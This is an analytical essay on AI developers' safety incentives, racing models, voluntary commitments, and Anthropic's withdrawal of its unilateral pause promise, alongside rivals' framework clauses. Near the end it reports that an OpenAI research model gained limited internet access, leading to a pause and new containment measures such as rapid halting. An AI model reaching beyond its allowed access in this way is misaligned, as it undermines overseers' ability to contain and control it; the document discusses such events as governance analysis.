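| Strong competition, no law | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Weaker competition, no law | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 | Refuses | Adopts |
| A law that binds everyone | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Adopts | Adopts |

One company values safety and reputation seven times as much as the other, but an outsider can tell this only from the middle row. From the top row, an outsider learns that both values are below 40, and from the bottom row learns nothing about either value.

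The problem gets worse when companies face different conditions. A market leader with loyal customers might lose only 5 by adopting the safeguard, so it would adopt with an R of 20. A struggling rival with R = 35 and L = 30 would refuse. A grader who looked only at conduct would wrongly rank the leader above the rival, which has the higher R.

Even in the middle row, the grader can't tell a concern for safety from a fear of bad publicity, because R includes both. The difference may not matter much for a public release, but it matters more for how a company uses a model internally, where nobody outside is watching. Published grades mostly affect the reputation part of R.

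L also depends on what rivals decide. Suppose two companies both have R = 35, and each loses 30 if the other skips the safeguard and nothing if the other adopts it. Each will then do what it expects the other to do. If it is unsure, it will adopt the safeguard as long as it sees at least a one-in-six chance that its rival will. If R were 15, that chance would have to be at least five in six, and if R were 5, neither company would adopt the safeguard even if it were certain that the other would.

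The model is crude because real safeguards come in degrees and a company has to guess L. Managers who want to release a product have a reason to guess high.

### Races with one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal treatment of this pressure. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its ability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it does not, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.

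A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same level of precautions, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so its expected payoff rises by ε*se*/μ. But the reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams take complete precautions.

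Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the probability of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from those formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no abilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
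| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Every team in the table thinks a disaster is equally bad. Yet with e = 1 and no knowledge of abilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. The increase comes from the added rivals, since no team has become more reckless by temperament.

A team's precautions also depend on its lead. When every team knows every team's ability, the best team always wins, and its precautions equal its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.9 takes precautions of 0.9, but the same team with a lead of 0.2 takes precautions of only 0.2. A front-runner may therefore become less cautious because a rival is catching up.

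In the table, teams are also safest when they know least, which is awkward for anyone who wants companies to publish more about their models. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, but say that secrecy can undermine trust. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because of the set-up. In a single race, a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, while firms that are both trying to hold back need to see that the other is doing so. Neither result is about publishing safety practices, which is what graders mostly ask for.

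*Racing to the precipice* makes severe assumptions: there is one finish line and one winner, precautions always slow a team down, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. Today's developers, however, sell competing models side by side and overtake one another every few months. The paper's model is best read as showing that competition alone can produce large differences in caution, and its percentages should not be taken as forecasts.

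There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players had much less at stake than executives do, but attitudes to risk alone don't easily explain the pattern.

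### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Drug companies also gain a great deal from being first, but they mostly don't skimp on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. All three were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

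They argue that each of these pressures is weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and even developers and regulators have trouble measuring it. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would cost more than the company or its insurer could pay, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. In the simple model, pF is small, and so is the part of R that comes from customers.

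Companies that would all prefer a safer industry therefore face a collective action problem: each does better by cutting corners, and all end up worse off. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that the others will cooperate
- a larger benefit when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain from exploiting the others' cooperation
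- a worse outcome when nobody cooperates

The simple model above leaves out the business a company can take from its rival by skipping the safeguard while the rival keeps it. Suppose that gain is 30. A company with R = 35 then gets 25 by adopting (35 minus the cost of 10) and 30 by skipping, so even complete trust in its rival is no longer enough to make it adopt. An expected penalty of 10 for skipping would be enough. If the rival adopts, skipping would then be worth 20, compared with 25 for adopting. If the rival skips, the company would lose 5 by adopting and 10 by skipping.

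Askell and colleagues assume that companies gain an advantage by being first, but acknowledge that it may be small, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. A smaller advantage would give companies less reason to hurry. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. It may also be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. This is a serious problem for most current safety frameworks because they are vague, and a company can't reward its rivals for keeping promises that nobody can check.

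### Voluntary promises with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) asked whether promises could fix the problem. In their model, two developers race for a large prize, and each takes precautions either throughout the race or not at all. Ignoring precautions is cheaper and faster, but a developer that does so may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won.

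Suppose the prize is worth 100, cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Leaving aside the small running costs and income, two safe developers get 50 each. Two unsafe ones get 37.5 each, because they share the prize, reach it 1.5 times as fast and keep it half the time. An unsafe developer facing a safe one doesn't have to share the prize, so it expects 75 and the safe one gets nothing. Each is therefore better off cutting corners whatever the other does, and both end up with 37.5 instead of 50.

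At this speed, the dilemma exists when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers come to choose safety without outside pressure. Below it, both developers do better by ignoring the precautions, and Han and colleagues count a rule requiring them as over-regulation.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other, before the race, to take precautions. The promise holds only if both agree, and either the other developer or an outside institution slows down anyone who breaks it. A developer that refuses to promise faces no penalty. They simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. When the risk was low, developers that openly took risks and made no promises did well. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the winning strategy was to promise, keep the promise if the other side had also made it, and punish cheats.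 Where punishing also set the punisher back a lot, some developers did well by promising and then cheating.

Han and colleagues use the phrase "voluntary commitments" differently from the White House. In their work, developers are free to stay out, but those who join accept a penalty for breaking their word. The 2023 White House pledges and the Seoul promises had no such penalty, so their result offers little support for them.

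Competitor clauses, under which a company keeps a safeguard only if its rivals do, have a more encouraging parallel in the simulation, where the winning developers also ignored precautions when the other side would not promise. A company with such a clause may therefore be sincere, or it may be looking for a way out, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

The claim about over-regulation depends on who bears the harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which set out the underlying model, the risk is personal to the developer that ignores precautions. The public doesn't appear in the sums. If a disaster had a 30% chance of happening and would kill thousands of bystanders, the model would still put it in the range where cutting corners is better for everyone. For the dangers that safety frameworks cover, that range should be much smaller. (Three of the four authors had a grant from the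 Future of Life Institute.)

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a variant closer to what graders do. With some probability, outsiders find out that a developer has ignored precautions, and its product then earns nothing because nobody will adopt it. A grader that makes discovery more likely could have much the same effect as a fine, provided customers do stay away.

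### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies made promises with no penalty for breaking them long before AI companies did. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership.

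King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies had to do but set no targets. For example, a company had to reduce its waste but could decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody had to check the assessments. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

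King and Lenox could test whether this worked because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They used reports from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

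Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members, as were larger companies, better-known ones and those in dirtier branches of the industry. This fits the idea that a company with a poor record has the most to gain from looking like everyone else. King and Lenox call this effect a "smoke screen".

Members also cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2.

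King and Lenox's study makes it unlikely that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement much, but it doesn't show that the programme made them worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990 and so has little power to detect an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. And non-members may have improved because the programme drew attention to them.

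A similar idea worked better in the nuclear power industry. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, and it twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. The industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so L was probably smaller. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". A trade association can't easily impose them itself, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

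The chemical industry moved some way in this direction by adding a compulsory security programme with third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 includes external auditors, which Responsible Care lacked for its first decade.

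Graders of AI companies may learn little about a company's conduct from the fact that it joined a scheme, and schemes may even attract the companies that most need protection from criticism. The evidence on AI pledges looks better in one respect, since the companies that signed in 2023 include most of those with the highest safety grades. But no law makes AI companies report near-disasters as chemical plants must report emissions. Without such data, nobody can compare signers with non-signers as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care.

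### Three standards for one decision

If conduct depends so much on circumstances, a grader has to decide what to compare it with. The grader could use at least three standards: an absolute level of safety, what other companies do, or what was feasible for the company given its incentives. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally shows how much the grade can depend on which standard is used.

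By an absolute standard, the decision was a step backwards. A dangerous model without adequate safeguards is just as dangerous when rivals have one too. The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to grade by this standard, and the reviewers want Anthropic to reverse the change. They called the retreat from such promises a "moving goalpost". A legislator, or anyone else deciding whether the public is safe enough, needs this standard.

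Compared with its peers, Anthropic looks ordinary. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause, and several other companies have no safety framework. A customer or job applicant choosing between companies may want this comparison. But a company graded against its peers can improve its standing by doing nothing while the others get worse.

If a grader judges the company by what was feasible, the grade depends heavily on L. A company that stopped work alone might lose most of its business, and Anthropic argues that others would carry on. If that is right, a company with a very high R would also have dropped the promise, so we can infer little about Anthropic's values from the decision. The grader would then check whether the company kept the parts that were still feasible, such as a commitment to pause when it has a clear lead. The grader could also reasonably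 criticise the original promise, because Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023 and a promise that holds only while it requires little sacrifice was never worth much.

The feasibility standard is sometimes the stricter one. Writing a system card costs little compared with training a model, and few customers would probably leave because of it, so competition is a poor excuse for xAI's release of Grok 4 without one. With c and L both low, refusing to publish one suggests that R is low too. Google DeepMind's decision not to publish its whistleblower policy is a milder example.

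Costly choices that nobody forced on a company are better evidence of what it values. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That is decent evidence that Anthropic highly values those limits, or its reputation for keeping them. It is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a risk of biological attack.

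Public statements are much weaker evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they support having the option to slow or pause development, but only if other leading companies in several countries stop at the same time and on terms everyone can verify. In the simple model, a company with R = 35 would say this sincerely, but a company with R = 5 could also say it if it expected never to have to act on it.

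### Companies help to make the rules

The main objection to judging companies by what was feasible is that they help decide what is feasible when they lobby over laws that would bind their rivals. A company that helps defeat a safety law and then says competition leaves it no choice is partly to blame for that competitive pressure.

AI companies try to influence the rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections. The table shows where five companies stood on three state bills, according to the Future of Life Institute.

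| Company | California SB 1047 (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | Endorsed |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Google's trade group opposed | Google's trade group opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Trade group opposed |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its chief executive, supported it | No public position | No public position |

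OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required third-party evaluations, saying that the bill's requirements would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. The governor vetoed it. If OpenAI had later cut back its own outside testing because rivals did less, a grader would have good reason to give that excuse little weight, since OpenAI had opposed the bill. In fact, the Index's reviewers rank OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its external testing.

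One reply to the objection is that a grader can judge lobbying by the same standard as any other decision. A company that supports a law binding everyone doesn't lose customers to less careful rivals, so competition is a poor excuse for opposing one. In the simple model, lobbying can also reveal differences between companies that behave identically before and after a law. Before the law, both companies refuse the safeguard and get 0. Once the law makes everyone adopt it, the company with R = 35 gains 25 and the company with R = 5 loses 5, so only the first should want the law.

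Real companies' positions on bills are harder to interpret. A company may oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, or because it wants a single national law, which was OpenAI's stated reason for resisting state rules. A company may also gain less from a state law if the law doesn't bind foreign rivals. If L fell only to 15, for example, the company with R = 35 would gain 10 instead of 25. Support is ambiguous too. Han and colleagues note that strict rules are harder on start-ups, and a large company may want them for that reason. xAI got an F in the Index even though Musk had backed the toughest of the three bills. Perhaps he wanted rules that would bind everyone, or perhaps he had given up nothing by supporting the bill.

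Another reply is that few companies have much control over the rules. Illinois passed its law even though a trade group that includes Google and Meta opposed it. A small developer, or one that supported a law and lost, can fairly say that it did not choose its circumstances. A grader should therefore use judgement to discount the excuse in proportion to what the company did to create those circumstances, and should not discount it for companies that did nothing to create them.

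The amount a company spends on lobbying is a poor guide to whether it supports safety rules. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1.2 million, both records. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). A grader who counted only dollars would rate Anthropic below OpenAI, even though Anthropic has endorsed more of the state laws. Campaign money also supports both sides. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the main group opposing AI regulation disclosed no new donations in the third quarter, while groups that favour safety rules had become a major source of funds.

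A more useful record would list the provisions a company tried to add, weaken or remove, alongside the reasons it later gives for its own conduct. It would also have to cover what others do on the company's behalf. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any super PACs, the groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, but its co-founder Greg Brockman helped start one. Google and Meta belong to a trade association that opposed the Illinois law. Unless a company publicly disagrees with its trade association, a grader can reasonably treat the association's position as partly the company's.

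## Promises to pause, and their withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise 29 months later, before its models had reached the capability levels at which it expected the promise to become very burdensome. Anthropic publishes every version of the policy that contained the promise, so outsiders can trace how the wording changed.

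### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's first policy included a commitment, in bold type near the start, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models were reaching. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better methods.

Anthropic planned to test a model for dangerous abilities every time its effective computing power (a measure that also counts better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold margin before the danger point, so a model that only just passed one test would still be short of that point at the next.

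If a model set off the warning and the required security was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume once the security was in place, or if it found that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the model's weights and executives would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It explained in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because taking them into account could start a "race to the bottom".

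The policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help with defence. Anthropic might then loosen its rules, but only after consulting governments, and it would explain its case publicly as far as possible. Its board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee the company.

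Anthropic described the pause commitment as perhaps the most notable part of its policy, which it said it was adopting "unilaterally". It wrote this in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

### How the exception grew

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic would now stop training only if it could not protect a model's weights well enough from theft. If protections against misuse were missing, it would delay the model's release but could continue training. The company could also use interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and expected to rarely need anything stronger.

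A new footnote contained a much broader competitor clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the additional risk it created would then be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

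This reversed the 2023 footnote. The original exception required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, but now a careless American rival could be enough.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before building models at the level below. In May, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it activated that month, arguing that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

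### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic moved protection against theft by states from its commitments to its recommendations, as GovAI points out. It also stopped listing the specific safeguards that future, more dangerous models would need.

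It kept its existing safeguards, including its filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, its anonymous reporting channel and the yearly outside check on procedure.

The main additions were regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as binding. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

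Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, described in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Both promises apply only to a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The table compares the promises for a model whose safeguards are not ready.

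| Situation | 2023 policy | October 2024 policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Pause, unless interim measures are enough | Delay while the lead lasts, if the model is highly capable |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Pause, unless interim measures are enough | Delay until Anthropic matches them, if the model is highly capable |
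| A close rival has weak safeguards and an equally dangerous model | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the danger and press for regulation | No promise to delay |

Anthropic says it is preparing for the situation in the bottom row. The other two rows require clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models or safeguards, and Anthropic admits it will often lack that evidence.

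Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing outside the two situations. Any company is already free to pause, so the addition only describes Anthropic's attitude. A second April revision let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and gave it a veto over the reviewers. Anthropic had guaranteed that all staff with regular clearance could see the unredacted reports, but in July it reduced this guarantee to at least 200 employees.

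Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for a highly capable model in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count as a dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Both remaining promises to delay depend on this threshold, which Anthropic says has "proven difficult to operationalize". On 2 December it still listed the July text, version 3.4, as current.

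### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main argument was that pausing is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to plan for.

Explaining version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that two of its hopes from 2023 had not worked out. It had expected capability thresholds to produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity", particularly for biological weapons, in which it could no longer show that the risk was low but could not show that it was high either. It applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak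 case for asking others to do the same.

It had also hoped that governments would be more willing to act by the time models were this capable. In its view, policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and there had been little progress on safety in Washington.

Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic had foreseen that problem in 2023 and had hoped to solve it with governments. It cited RAND, whose highest security level is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

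Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the drafting of version 3.0 at Anthropic. He argues more broadly that rigid promises are useful only if a company can predict what will be worth doing years later. If it predicts badly, it has to spend effort on the wrong things.

Karnofsky considers the filters against biological misuse a partial success. The goal was difficult but achievable, and he doubts that the many teams involved would have cooperated to reach it without something like the policy. He thinks the results on security were more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, including by limiting how fast data could leave its network. He worries that this took attention away from duller improvements that protect against more kinds of attack. For later security levels, he saw no realistic way to comply in time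 without pausing, possibly for years. Staff could either try measures that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline came late.

Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted the company's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

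On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. The stakes were fairly low, because crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and it published a report on sabotage by its model anyway. The pressure to reach a favourable judgement would presumably be much greater if the result could stop the company's work.

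Karnofsky's argument is persuasive about the old policy, but it also counts against parts of the new one. Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model is highly capable, and if the company has a clear lead, finding that a model is highly capable could still lead to a delay. Version 3.0 therefore weakens but does not remove the incentive to find that a model is below the threshold.

### The critics

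According to Axios, the AI Safety Index's reviewers thought Anthropic and its three main rivals had undermined safety frameworks across the industry by "moving the goalposts" on pausing. The charge is serious because companies are supposed to choose thresholds in advance so that they can't choose more convenient ones later, when they have a valuable model to release. Anthropic can reply that it changed its policy early and gave its reasons. But it could have explained the problem and kept the promise until it had to act.

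Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is more concerned with trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanks Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promise, which he prefers to breaking it quietly later. But he thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would.

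He presents much evidence that people did rely on them. When a critic complained that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that they were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, says Anthropic used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more open to strict regulation.

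Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded much of this. He said the first policy and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this reflected poor judgement, including his own. He thought the policy had played some role in recruitment, but questioned whether it had harmed the prospects for regulation.

Mowshowitz concludes that readers should treat everything in the new policy as a statement of intent. He also says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

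GovAI's researchers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were particularly concerned that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the world. They expect much less reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and defending the release. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and the researchers also worry that these companies might copy its decision to drop the promise but not its risk reports or Roadmap.

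Their first reaction was negative, but they ended up mildly in favour. They saw three options for Anthropic:

- It could keep the promise and actually pause, which would mean falling behind.
- It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else.

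They preferred the last. They also valued the new reporting on models that Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that the company had not weakened any existing safeguard. Still, they wanted more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters, almost three months before the target date. The goal was for the system to at least match everything that participants in the company's bug bounty could find. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals can motivate a company without the threat of a pause. But the evidence is weaker than an outside assessment would be, because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

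### Was the promise binding, and did it matter?

Part of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic had ever bound itself. GovAI stress that the competitor clause made every commitment conditional in principle. That is true of the policy from October 2024 onwards, but it describes the 2023 policy poorly. In that earlier version, Anthropic expressly refused to take rivals' models into account and called its requirements "difficult, binding constraints". Anyone who joined the company or publicly supported it in the policy's first year had good reason to think the promise was firm.

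The 2024 clause was narrower than the current policy. It applied only if another developer had reached a dangerous level or was about to, and it required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach that level first. So the claim that version 3.0 merely made an old condition more visible is only partly true.

The other disagreement is about whether a promise has any value if the company would break it under pressure. Karnofsky and GovAI think it has little value and does harm by rewarding convenient risk assessments. Mowshowitz thinks the embarrassment of breaking the promise was the only thing enforcing it, and that Anthropic has now given that up. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise.

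Anthropic's experience suggests that the value of a promise to pause depends on how achievable the required safeguard is. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to build better filters, so a conditional promise can work before anyone tests whether the company would keep it. For safeguards that nobody knows how to build, the same promise seems to have mostly created pressure to deny that they were needed.

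This points to an option missing from GovAI's list. Anthropic could have kept a firm promise to pause if it failed to maintain its existing safeguards, and dropped the promise only for safeguards it considers out of reach. It does commit to maintaining the existing ones whatever its rivals do, but GovAI note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to do so. A company that expects to maintain its safeguards would give up little by promising to pause if it didn't, and outsiders could check that promise much more easily than one about future models.

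### Clauses at other companies

Three of Anthropic's main rivals had made their own safeguards depend on other companies before version 3.0, in different ways.

OpenAI's clause was the most detailed. Under its April 2025 framework, the company could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. But it had to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

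Google DeepMind's promise was looser. In its first framework, from May 2024, it planned to pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It did not specify which companies it meant, how similar their measures had to be, or what it would still do if they refused.

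Meta instead built the comparison into the thresholds of its 2025 framework, since replaced, with the words "uniquely enable". Under that wording, Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival's model was equally dangerous, and Meta would not have to invoke an exception or announce anything.

OpenAI's wording is the easiest to hold a company to, because it sets a minimum level of safety (higher than the rival's) and requires disclosure. Anthropic's 2024 clause required an acknowledgement and lobbying, but set no minimum.

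Version 3.0 cannot have caused the changes at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which came before it, and this complicates GovAI's worry about imitation. Both changes came within about six months of Anthropic's 2024 footnote, though, and may have drawn on it. The companies also faced the same competition and could easily have reached similar conclusions on their own.

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the option of a coordinated pause. This option follows from the collective action argument, but it requires nothing of either company until its rivals agree, so it is not a substitute for the promise that Anthropic withdrew.

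### Companies that did pause

OpenAI then twice stopped some of its work without waiting for anyone else. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios reported the pause in an article about OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules.

In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment, and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

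These pauses show that a company can sometimes pause unilaterally despite competition. A leading company stopped its most valuable work for 11 days while its rivals were free to continue. But the September pause followed an accident that OpenAI could fix by itself, and a model that escapes onto the internet endangers the company's own systems and reputation. Anthropic's old policy might have required it to stop for years over a danger it could not prove, until it had safeguards that nobody had invented. An 11-day pause is very little evidence about whether any company would do that.

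Anthropic also announced on 30 November that it would delay the release of its next frontier model by six weeks, to give researchers time to develop new protections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the protections concern unauthorised hacking, and that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying a release sets a company back less than halting training, because the company can keep improving the model and using it internally.

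Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the model was very powerful, or thought that six weeks would lose Anthropic few customers. Either way, the rise is some evidence that visible restraint is not always commercially disastrous. It also makes the delay a poor test of whether Anthropic would accept a large loss for safety, so the delay probably falls short of what Mowshowitz had in mind.

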